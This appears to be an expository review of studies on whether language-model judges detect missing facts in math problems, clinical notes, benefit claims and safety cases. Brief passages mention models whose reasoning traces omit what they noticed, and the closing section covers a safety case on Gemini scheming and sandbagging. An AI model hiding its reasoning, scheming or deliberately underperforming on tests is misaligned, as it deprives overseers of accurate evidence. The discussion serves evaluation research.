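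On 274 problems with missing premises, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained this way scored 51.7 on a scale based on these categories. A version trained to say "I don't know" scored 48.7, and one trained only on solvable problems scored 8.7. The advantage over "I don't know" training is modest, especially since the scale gives more credit to the responses that the new method rewards. Accuracy on school-level math was 91.5% with the new method, compared with 93.9% after training only on solvable problems.

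### How far to trust a trace

Reasoning models don't always say what they think, as the title of a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues puts it. If a model writes that the manufacturer has probably run the alarm test and then approves version A, the stated reason may not be why it approved it. The remark would still be good evidence that the model noticed the gap, because it names the missing item.

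Vague doubt in a trace is much weaker evidence that the model noticed a gap. Huang and colleagues counted steps containing words such as "wait", "but" and "check". With one of their prompts, Qwen3 Plus wrote an average of 85 such steps when it failed on missing-premise problems and 87 on complete problems, so these words are evidently part of how the model writes. Li and Gu avoid this problem by telling their judge that hesitation doesn't count and that the trace must identify what prevents a definite answer. They also hide the final answer from the judge, so that an abstention can't influence its verdict on the trace.

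Even a specific remark about missing information could be a habit. Both Gu and colleagues and Li and Gu measured detection only on questions that lacked information, so they have no false-alarm rate to compare with their detection rates. Running the same judge on traces from complete questions would show how much of the detection rate is due to habit.

A model that doesn't mention a gap may still have noticed it. Li and Gu's original 4-billion-parameter model abstained correctly on 190 questions. The judge found that the model recognized a gap in 316 traces, but 135 of those led to unsupported answers, so at most 181 led to abstentions. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 9 questions for which the judge found no recognition in the trace. The judge may have overlooked a remark in some of these traces, but otherwise the model acted on a gap that its trace didn't mention.

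Training can weaken the evidence further if it rewards or penalizes what a model writes in its trace. Under the reward used by Tsvilodub and colleagues, a model can get a higher reward by stopping soon after it mentions the gap, or by mentioning the gap later. They checked whether training delayed the first mention and found that it stayed in about the same place or moved earlier. With a different reward, a model could learn to leave the gap out of its trace and approve anyway, and its tolerance would then look like a failure to notice.

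## Reviews of records with a fact left out

Most of those studies used math problems. Fox and colleagues' test is closer to the hospital's task. Their judges can compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation, but nobody tells them which fact the note lacks.

The notes imitate those of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54 to 86% of errors in such drafts.

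### Building notes with a known gap

Researchers often grade AI scribes against notes that clinicians wrote. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections they used. A judge that correctly reported a missing fact could therefore look wrong, so they built their test from the transcripts instead:

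1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note.
2. Three more model calls check the list for unsupported facts, trivia and information from outside the transcript.
3. A model repairs the clinician's note until it agrees with the list.
4. Other models find every place where the note states a particular fact.
5. The researchers' software deletes the fact from some or all of those places.
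6. Models from two families check that the deletion worked and that the note still reads naturally.

The first step seems reliable. For consultations that already had a list by human authors, it recovered 646 of their 650 facts.

Deleting a fact completely proved difficult. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace failed the final check. Fox and colleagues therefore grade each omission by what survives:

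- *complete removal*: nothing survives (150 pairs)
- *fragment trace*: part of the statement or a closely related phrase survives (86 pairs)
- *restatement trace*: a second mention of the whole fact survives elsewhere (57 pairs)

They also grade the severity of each omission. A critical omission, such as a missing drug allergy, could change treatment or put the patient at risk. A supporting one weakens the record, and a peripheral one has no plausible consequence for care. Without written criteria, two models agreed on these grades only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric and a different pair of models, agreement rose to 0.66. Where the two disagreed, the test uses the lower grade.

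The result is 500 pairs, each with an intact note and a flawed copy. Five were unusable because a prompt-writing program had already been given their consultations. The other 495 contain 293 omissions and 202 commissions. Many of these pairs use the same intact note, so there are only 112 different intact notes among them.

### What the judges caught

Fox and colleagues built eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Each judge checked either only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model without reasoning.

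| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
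| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. The four judges instructed to look for omissions reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Part of the difference between commissions and omissions is still unsurprising, because the other four judges had no such instruction, and a judge that passes a note that omits the patient's allergy may be following its prompt.

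The best judge scored somewhat higher on critical omissions (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57). We would expect a much higher score on critical omissions if it had been noticing most gaps and dismissing the trivial ones.

Paired scores also overstate how well a judge would work in practice. If a judge gives the complete dosing dossier 8.4 and version A 8.1, the paired test counts that as a success. But the hospital sees only one version of each dossier, so it can't compare the two scores. If another manufacturer's complete dossier gets 7.9 because it is badly written, any cutoff that flags version A will also flag that dossier.

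The last two columns of the table show the results for judges that saw one note at a time. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the intact ones. The other six judges flagged intact and incomplete notes at nearly the same rate. None of the eight met Fox and colleagues' standard for usable detection, which limits false alarms to 10%.

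### More flags without better separation

A judge may flag more incomplete notes because it has become better at telling them from intact ones, or only because it has lowered its threshold for flagging any note. *AUC* removes the effect of the threshold. It is the probability that a judge rates a random incomplete note as worse than a random intact one, with ties counting as half, so chance is again 0.5.

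Starting from the simplest judge, Fox and colleagues' first three remedies worked like this:

- *Scope.* Telling the judge to check completeness as well raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms rose from 8.9% to 31.8%.
- *Format.* Asking that judge for a score instead of a yes or no lowered detection to 4.7% and false alarms to 5.7%.
- *Repeated votes.* Combining eight scores raised detection to 8.3% and false alarms to 6.5%.

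Separation improved slightly over the three steps, with AUC rising from 0.503 to 0.575, but most of the large changes in detection came from shifts in the threshold.

Changing the prompt's wording helped more. Fox and colleagues tested a judge from their own company's evaluation product. Its prompt included a statement that omissions are not errors, and deleting that statement didn't help. Adding an instruction to report important omissions then raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, still above the 10% limit.

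The final remedy was GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. It runs a judge on examples, shows another model what went wrong, has that model rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrite if it scores better. For a judge that checks individual facts, GEPA improved paired discrimination by 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to choose between rewrites. On 47 new consultations, the chosen prompt did 2.3 points worse than the original. The best of the eight judges gained only 0.4 points on new consultations.

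In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw similar threshold shifts when judges assessed chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across three models, several scoring methods and two datasets, excluding one setting where the scoring was circular.

Giving Llama 3.3 worked examples and telling it to search for missing information raised its detection of incomplete answers from 4% to 47% on one dataset. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but the same changes lowered GPT-5 Mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58, so DeLucia and colleagues' description of AUC as flat under such changes isn't quite right. The changes made the judges flag more answers without reliably improving how well they separated incomplete answers from complete ones.

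### Listing the facts before checking them

An omission leaves no text for a judge to question, so Fox and colleagues replaced the open question with many closed ones. Their pipeline is a version of the enumerate-then-check method that helped models find missing information in math problems:

1. One model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. The average is about 39.
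2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest. About 38 remain.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A model takes a second look at the facts that the judge reported as absent.
5. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

If a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, the first step adds it to the list and the second should grade it as critical. If the judge then can't find the allergy in the note, the pipeline flags the note and names the allergy.

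GEPA had produced a prompt based on the same idea in an earlier search. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note, all in a single model call. The prompt was nearly useless without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave most intact notes a perfect 10, so Fox and colleagues could flag any note that scored lower. They ran it three times and took the majority verdict.

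| | Best of the eight judges | Pipeline | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions flagged | – | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.634 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, commissions | 0.939 | 0.661 | 0.978 |

Both methods are clearly better than the eight simpler judges, but they still miss most omissions. If 300 of 1,000 notes lacked a fact, the pipeline would pass about 907 notes, 226 of them incomplete, and the evolved prompt would pass about 846, 189 of them incomplete. Approval would therefore lower the chance that a note lacks a fact only from 30% to 25% with the pipeline, or to 22% with the evolved prompt. Approval by the best of the eight simpler judges would barely change that chance.

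The evolved prompt costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. However, the prompt flags a note with only a number, while the pipeline names the missing fact. The pipeline is weak at detecting added false statements (commissions) because they don't remove any true facts from the note, so anyone using it would need a separate judge for them.

The rule the pipeline uses to flag a note matters as much as its list of facts. With 38 facts on the list, omitting one lowers the note's coverage by less than 3 percentage points. Intact notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so a coverage cutoff separates them poorly. On a subset of 131 omissions, a coverage cutoff detected 7.6% with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, a rule that flags a note if any critical fact is absent detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

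Fox and colleagues also tested which part of the method helps, and found that listing the facts helps less than requiring a separate verdict on each one. On that subset, a judge that gave one score per note had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.634, and adding reasoning as well raised it to 0.699. A simpler form of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on each fact but no severity grades, reached 0.786.

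The evidence that the evolved prompt's instructions help is weaker. With the same reasoning budget, the evolved prompt had a paired discrimination of 0.669 and the plain completeness prompt had 0.670. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt would also give intact notes a perfect 10. If it would, it might detect omissions just as well without any instruction to list facts.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

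Neither method works when the note still states the deleted fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the evolved prompt flagged 4 (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate.

Suppose a doctor finds a positive Murphy's sign, a pain response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The note records it under "Examination" and again in the diagnosis, and someone then deletes the first mention. The pipeline checks whether the note records the sign, and the correct answer is yes because the diagnosis still mentions it. The pipeline doesn't check whether the sign is recorded under the right heading. In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving mention was under a different heading.

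A clinician could reasonably object that such a note isn't missing anything. In 37 of the 61 pairs, the remaining mention of the fact was in the assessment and plan, where someone who read the whole note would find it. Fox and colleagues reply that the fact is no longer in the section that is supposed to record it, and they suggest checking each section separately.

This kind of gap could matter more in the dosing dossier. Its reliability analysis might mention that the alarm passed its failure test, even though the section with the results is missing. A judge that only looked for a mention of the test would miss the gap, so a useful checklist would have to require the results themselves.

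### How far the results reach

Fox and colleagues ran the eight judges without reasoning and let them write at most 1,024 tokens, to match the budgets of working systems. Reasoning raised one plain judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. It also improved performance on commissions, so the gap between omissions and commissions didn't close, although this comparison included only 20 commissions. The main results therefore describe cheap, quick judges better than they describe the most careful review a current model could do.

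They also come from one model family. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't run with reasoning fully off. It scored 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the asymmetry held. Gemini was better than the GPT family at detecting omissions in single notes. As a plain scoring judge, it detected 19.9% of them with 2.1% false alarms, while the GPT family detected 4.7% with 5.7% false alarms on the same design. When any score below 10 counted as a flag, Gemini detected 44.9% with 9.6% false alarms, which is usable by Fox and colleagues' standard.

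The pipeline's advantage was also smaller with Gemini. On the subset used for that comparison, the pipeline detected 22.1% of omissions and the plain judge detected 16.5%, and both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. So whether a judge needs a list to detect any omissions depends on the model.

The result may also be circular, because the pipeline resembles the method Fox and colleagues used to build the test. Both start with a list of facts from the transcript, made by the same model. A separate recipe with its own prompts and a different model for the list had a paired discrimination of 0.80 on omissions, which is good evidence against the objection. But that recipe also used a list of facts from the transcript, so its result doesn't show that clinicians would consider the same facts missing.

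Sebastian Fox, the lead author, designed the pipeline that the paper recommends and works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools. Fox was also the physician who reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten without knowing which verdict came from which. Fox later graded ten facts that had triggered flags, and confirmed only one as critical when grading blind and six on a second look, though all ten were clinically important. The prompts, note pairs and judgments on those pairs are public, so others can check these results.

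Fox and colleagues chose the decision rules after seeing some of the results, which is another reason for caution. The pipeline's rule did at least as well on omissions that were not used to choose it, detecting 27.8% of them. The false-alarm rates come from only 3 and 7 flags among 112 intact notes, and the 95% confidence interval for the evolved prompt extends to 12.3%.

The thresholds failed on real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes in which earlier checks had found no problem. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions, since real notes often lack several facts and the earlier checks could have missed them. With a lower cutoff chosen on the same notes, the evolved prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission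 and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would have to set its cutoff using its own documents.

### What physicians catch

Human reviewers miss many omissions too, but they may miss other errors at least as often. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had physicians review the replies. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

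*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the PcMED Project's summary of the same study, reports that physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average and that most didn't revise flawed drafts to fix the errors. An unrevised draft, like a model's approval, doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the problem or noticed it and let it pass.

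The physicians' detection rates are similar to those of Fox and colleagues' two methods, but the tasks differ too much to rank them. The physicians reviewed short messages without a source document. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians with access to the source found 50.4% of omissions.

People also may not find omissions as easily as they find errors. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on AI scribes, cites simulation studies to support the view that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent.

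People also disagree about what belongs in a record. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports six omissions in an audit of 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. A judge that passes such a draft may be applying the same standard as the physicians. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their test demands more complete notes than clinicians would normally write.

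### When the judge has to write the list

Fox and colleagues' methods take their lists from a transcript, which a reviewer of version A doesn't have. One of DeLucia and colleagues' scoring methods is closer to that reviewer's situation. A model sees a patient's question, along with two similar questions and clinicians' criteria for them. It writes its own criteria for a complete answer, then checks the chatbot's answer against each one.

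This form of enumerate-then-check performed at about chance, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.51 for all three models. On another dataset, where the judges received criteria written by clinicians, AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. Those scores are inflated because the same criteria had determined which answers counted as incomplete. Still, the contrast suggests, as do the answer-list experiments by Chen and colleagues, that checking items one by one is of little use if the list contains the wrong items.

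DeLucia and colleagues then compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians'. When both called an answer incomplete, they pointed to the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% they named entirely different problems. In one case, a clinician objected that advice on exercise in pregnancy didn't mention avoiding weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged the lack of warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If only the verdicts were scored, the judge would be counted as having found the clinician's gap, even though it named a different one.

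The judges' explanations also help show whether they missed a gap or noticed it and tolerated it. Depending on the scoring method, the explanations for 49 to 77% of wrongly approved answers showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. Adding worked examples to the simplest method lowered that share from 77% to 50%, but the share of wrongly approved answers in which the judge noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points. The examples apparently led judges to notice some gaps they would otherwise have missed, but not to reject the answers. GPT-5 Mini classified the explanations, which may not reflect everything the judges noticed.

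Past records can supply a better list. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary. For a new summary, their system selects the 100 sentences from the patient's record most likely to belong in it, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one.

Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. The system cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary, about a sixth as much as having a language model score every sentence.

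This supports Fox and colleagues' approach of building a list and checking each item, and suggests that a model's judgment of what is important is a weak point. But the clinicians reviewed only the candidates that the two systems raised, so the study doesn't show how many omissions both missed or how often the system would flag a complete summary. A model trained on past summaries may also learn to leave out whatever clinicians habitually left out. Similarly, training a model on past approvals of infusion pumps would help with the dossier only if those files were complete.

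Even when a checklist includes the missing fact, checking for it can be difficult. *COVERAGE-TRACE* uses a probability test that alters a fact in the source, instead of asking a model directly whether the summary contains that fact. On the same summaries, direct checks of a named fact reached an AUC of at most 0.64, compared with at least 0.76 for the probability test. Fox and colleagues' per-fact checks did much better than these direct checks on complete removals, with a paired discrimination of about 0.9. The direct checks in *COVERAGE-TRACE* used small models and adapted versions of other methods, so their results probably understate what a strong judge could do.

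The method's scores also depend partly on wording. Rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning made some summaries less probable too. Correcting for this lowered the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.62, so the method doesn't yet offer a clear advantage over a direct check by a strong model.

### When the checklist has a gap

A list can silently omit something, and a judge may trust the list too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet technical standards, which newer documents regularly replace. Each judge had to decide whether the standard cited in an answer was still in force. It saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other.

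In some runs, the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. With a complete record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
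|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The false statement that the standard was in force doesn't explain the whole drop, because catches also fell when the line was limited to the true statement that the record listed no replacement. Enumerate-then-check carries the same risk. If the hospital's checklist left out the alarm test, a judge that might have thought of the test unaided could treat the checklist as complete and approve version A.

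When Shah and colleagues warned the judges that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the cases they had missed when given the record without a warning, while Gemma caught few of them. False alarms also returned for older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The warning seems to have led the first three judges to check the documents again, with the same strengths and weaknesses they had without the record.

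For most of the misses, the judge made no comment. In a later exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the other evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, so it could recognize many of the conflicts when given an option to report them. The other three judges rarely or never used the option, so it is unclear whether they missed the conflicts or accepted the record.

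## Decisions on files with facts withheld

Shah and colleagues' judges made errors because their record of replaced standards had gaps. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, giving AI systems the full rules but Colorado unemployment insurance claims that lacked facts the rules required.

### Benefit claims with missing facts

A state official who handles such a claim can approve it, deny it or ask for more facts. Suppose a worker quits a week after an employer cuts their hourly pay from $35 to $25. The decision depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The official should also consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. If the file doesn't include this, the official has to find out before deciding.

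Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions, and withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of them. They tested three general models and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. With each question, every system received the relevant laws and the state's guidance for its officials. Unlike a model reviewing version A of the dossier, these systems were given the outside standard.

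The table shows how often each system responded correctly, first with an ordinary prompt and then with instructions to defer when critical facts were missing. A correct response meant making the right decision on a complete file and deferring on an incomplete one.

| System | Complete, ordinary prompt | Incomplete, ordinary prompt | Complete, told to defer | Incomplete, told to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
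| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the ordinary prompt, the systems usually decided complete cases correctly but deferred on only 15% of incomplete ones on average. They detected gaps more easily when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 deferred on 70% of the files that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred on 7% of those that lacked one. Version A lacks one item of six, so it is closer to the harder cases.

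The errors included denials as well as approvals. Sonnet 4.5 denied 94 of the 139 incomplete claims (68%), although none of those files contained a disqualifying fact. It deferred on about 11, which leaves roughly 34 approvals, so a test that counted only wrongful approvals would have made Sonnet look fairly cautious.

### Noticing a gap or obeying the prompt

The ordinary prompt included the instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph". A system that noticed a missing fact might still have made a decision because of that instruction. The 15% average therefore reflects both failures to notice missing facts and decisions made to follow the instruction, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

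Obedience to the prompt can't fully explain why models decided incomplete files. GPT 5.2 deferred on most of the files with four missing facts under the same prompt, so its wording allowed deferral. Sonnet 4.5 still decided 56% of the incomplete claims after the second prompt told it to answer "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing. In those cases it either failed to notice the gap or judged the missing fact unimportant.

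Much smaller models did better in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which replaced the evidence for 300 claims with material about other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims (14%), and one with 27 billion did so on 21 (7%). But having no relevant evidence is a much more obvious gap than missing one fact, so the result doesn't show that small models are good at noticing the kind of gap in version A.

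### What the instructions changed

Instructions to defer raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete files from 30% to 90% but lowered its score on complete files from 85% to 68%. As with Fox and colleagues' judges, the model may have become better at telling incomplete files from complete ones, or only more willing to defer.

With the instructions, GPT 5.2 could distinguish incomplete files from complete ones fairly well. Its extra deferrals certainly weren't random, because random deferrals on that scale would have cut the complete-file score to about 12%. It is harder to say whether the model could already make this distinction before it had the instructions.

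To answer that, we would need to know how often GPT 5.2 raised a false alarm by deferring on a complete file. The published score counts both false alarms and wrong decisions as errors, so the false-alarm rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 15% with the ordinary prompt, and it was at most 32% with the instructions. The score also stays the same if a wrong decision becomes a false alarm.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that each file raises some level of doubt, that the model defers when doubt exceeds a threshold, and that doubt levels for complete and incomplete files follow bell curves of equal width. It also assumes that every error on complete files under the instructions was a needless deferral.

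| False alarms, ordinary prompt | Detection if only the threshold moved | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 52% | 90% |
| 1% | 91% | 90% |

The published scores fit both cases. In the first, the model must have become much better at telling the files apart, while in the second, a lower threshold explains the whole improvement. A rate near 1% is plausible for a model whose prompt required a clear decision, and it would mean that GPT 5.2 had detected many of the gaps in files it still decided on.

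Besides changing the permission to defer, the second prompt instructed the systems to check every legal requirement, deadline and threshold, and to assume that claimants were available for work unless the file indicated otherwise. That assumption may have prevented some needless deferrals, which could be one reason Sonnet 4.5 also improved on complete files.

GPT 5.2 decided more often when Afane and colleagues combined the same instructions with five established prompting techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or having several copies debate. Deferral on incomplete files fell from 90% to between 49% and 64%, while scores on complete files rose from 68% to between 76% and 87%. When the researchers added explicit instructions to look for gaps, deferral rose to between 84% and 96%, and complete-file scores dropped to between 50% and 74%. This pattern looks largely like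 shifts in the model's threshold for deferring.

### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues' own method is called SPEC, for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It is a form of enumerate-then-check, the approach that Fox and colleagues used for clinical notes, but it takes its list from the rules instead of a transcript. Three *agents*, which are separate model calls with different instructions, work in sequence:

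1. A search step copies the relevant laws, guidance and case law word for word.
2. The first agent turns them into a checklist of required facts, without assessing the claim.
3. The second agent compares each item with the file. It either quotes the passage that satisfies the item or marks the item as unaddressed, then judges whether an unaddressed item is critical.
4. The third agent reviews both results and can overturn them.
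5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "Inconclusive" and names the missing facts.

The agents treat a statement in the file as true unless another statement contradicts it, but they must not treat silence as evidence for either side. If a file doesn't mention whether the worker objected to a pay cut, SPEC shouldn't conclude that the worker accepted it.

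SPEC, a checklist method run on Sonnet 4.5, scored 89% on both complete and incomplete files. With instructions alone, the same model had scored 90% on complete files and 44% on incomplete ones, so SPEC roughly doubled correct deferrals while barely changing accuracy on complete files. Its false-alarm rate was at most 11%, close to the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues use. This is better evidence than the GPT 5.2 result of an improved ability to tell complete files from incomplete ones, although it would be stronger if we knew how many errors on complete files were needless deferrals.

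The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Complete files | Incomplete files |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts instead of prompts written for each question | 86% | 83% |
| One agent for all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
| No separate checklist agent | 85% | 73% |
| No separate reviewing agent | 85% | 70% |

Even the one-agent version did much better on incomplete files than Sonnet 4.5 with instructions alone. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from making the model list and check the requirements, and less from dividing the work among agents. Afane and colleagues conclude that the reviewing agent contributes most to finding gaps, but the evidence for that ranking is weak because the difference between 70% and 75% is about seven questions.

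The test suits SPEC in some ways, because the questions and checklists draw on the same official guidance and the researchers made each gap by removing a fact from a complete scenario. But real files can be ambiguous or contain conflicting accounts, and people may disagree about which facts matter. Afane and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the method on actual claims.

Real claims also seem to be incomplete more often. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which officials sought more facts in 87% of claims, and they suggest that SPEC's advantage over other methods would be greater in practice. Its advantage would grow over the ordinary prompts, but not over GPT 5.2 with instructions to defer. If 87% of files were incomplete and the scores on complete and incomplete files stayed the same, SPEC would be right 89% of the time and GPT 5.2 87% of the time, the same as a system that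 deferred on every claim.

At that rate, a decision from SPEC would be weak evidence that the file was complete. Out of 1,000 claims, 870 would be incomplete and 130 complete. SPEC would decide about 96 of the incomplete claims and at most 130 complete ones, so at least 42% of its decisions would rest on files with critical gaps, even though it handles 89% of incomplete files correctly.

A hospital with guidance as specific as Colorado's could adapt SPEC to the dosing dossier. The first agent would list the six required items, and the second would have to quote the alarm test results or mark them as missing. If the guidance required only that the system be safe, the first agent would have to supply the list from its own knowledge, which is the weakness Chen and colleagues found.

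### Models reviewing safety arguments

A safety file often includes an assurance case, which starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "the dosing system is safe to use on this ward". The author breaks this claim into smaller ones, explains why they are enough to support it, and gives evidence for the smallest. For example, the claim that staff get a warning when a component fails might include the smaller claim that they get a warning when a sensor breaks, with the alarm failure test as evidence.

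The gap is visible if someone deletes only the alarm test and leaves the claim above it, but if they delete the whole branch, the argument looks complete, as version A does.

*LLMs as Judges* mostly concerns visible gaps. The researchers gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) the standard review criteria for Goal Structuring Notation and had them review four assurance cases. They used three types of prompt and repeated each review five times, collecting 960 reviews in total.

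One case was for a pump that delivers pain medication, similar to the dosing system. It had no evidence for its claim that the design prevents overinfusion (delivering too much of the drug). DeepSeek-R1 noticed this in one review and suggested adding pump test results or a hazard analysis. In another review, Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same gap but wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion also had no support, possibly because the two claims had the same label.

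All four models missed some unsupported claims in the pump case and in a case for a messaging server. The pump case marks where its argument is unfinished, so some of the gaps the models missed there were probably declared. The server case has no such markers, but a reader can still see that some of its claims lack support. A reader can notice either kind of gap without knowing what a complete safety file should contain.

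The models also reported problems that weren't there. The cases refer to supporting documents that the researchers didn't have, and the models sometimes criticized these references as vague. A hospital could cause similar false alarms by giving a model the main dossier without its appendices.

The study doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates because it had no agreed list of flaws to compare the reviews with. One researcher rated the reviews for qualities such as usefulness. All four models are also old, so the results show what kinds of mistake to test for, but not how often a current model would make them.

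Other researchers have asked models for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose safety case claims it can fly in current wind conditions. Unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes would be a defeater. Incomplete evidence is a defeater too, so a model that asks what could undermine each claim might discover that nobody tested the alarm. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined how well models find defeaters in two case studies.

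This kind of work is hard to score. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) points out that studies comparing models usually judge output by how well it matches something people made. If those people overlooked a gap, a model that also overlooks it is not marked down. Deleting known evidence from a complete case, as Fox and colleagues did with medical notes, would avoid this problem.

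### What human reviewers found missing

A review of a published safety case shows what a thorough search for gaps involves. In the 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. It said a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked sufficient ability in at least one of these.

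Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had six people examine it for about one day a week over three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit but found several things missing:

- The case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
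- It had no model of the system, so they couldn't tell whether its claims covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory.
- It did not describe in detail who would use the model inside Google or how people would oversee it.
- DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis, if it had one.
- It did not prove that Gemini wasn't *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on the tests.

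Most of these gaps were silent. The reviewers found them by comparing the case with what safety engineers in other industries expect and by working out for themselves how the model might cause harm. An ordinary reader would not have known from the text that it should include a system model.

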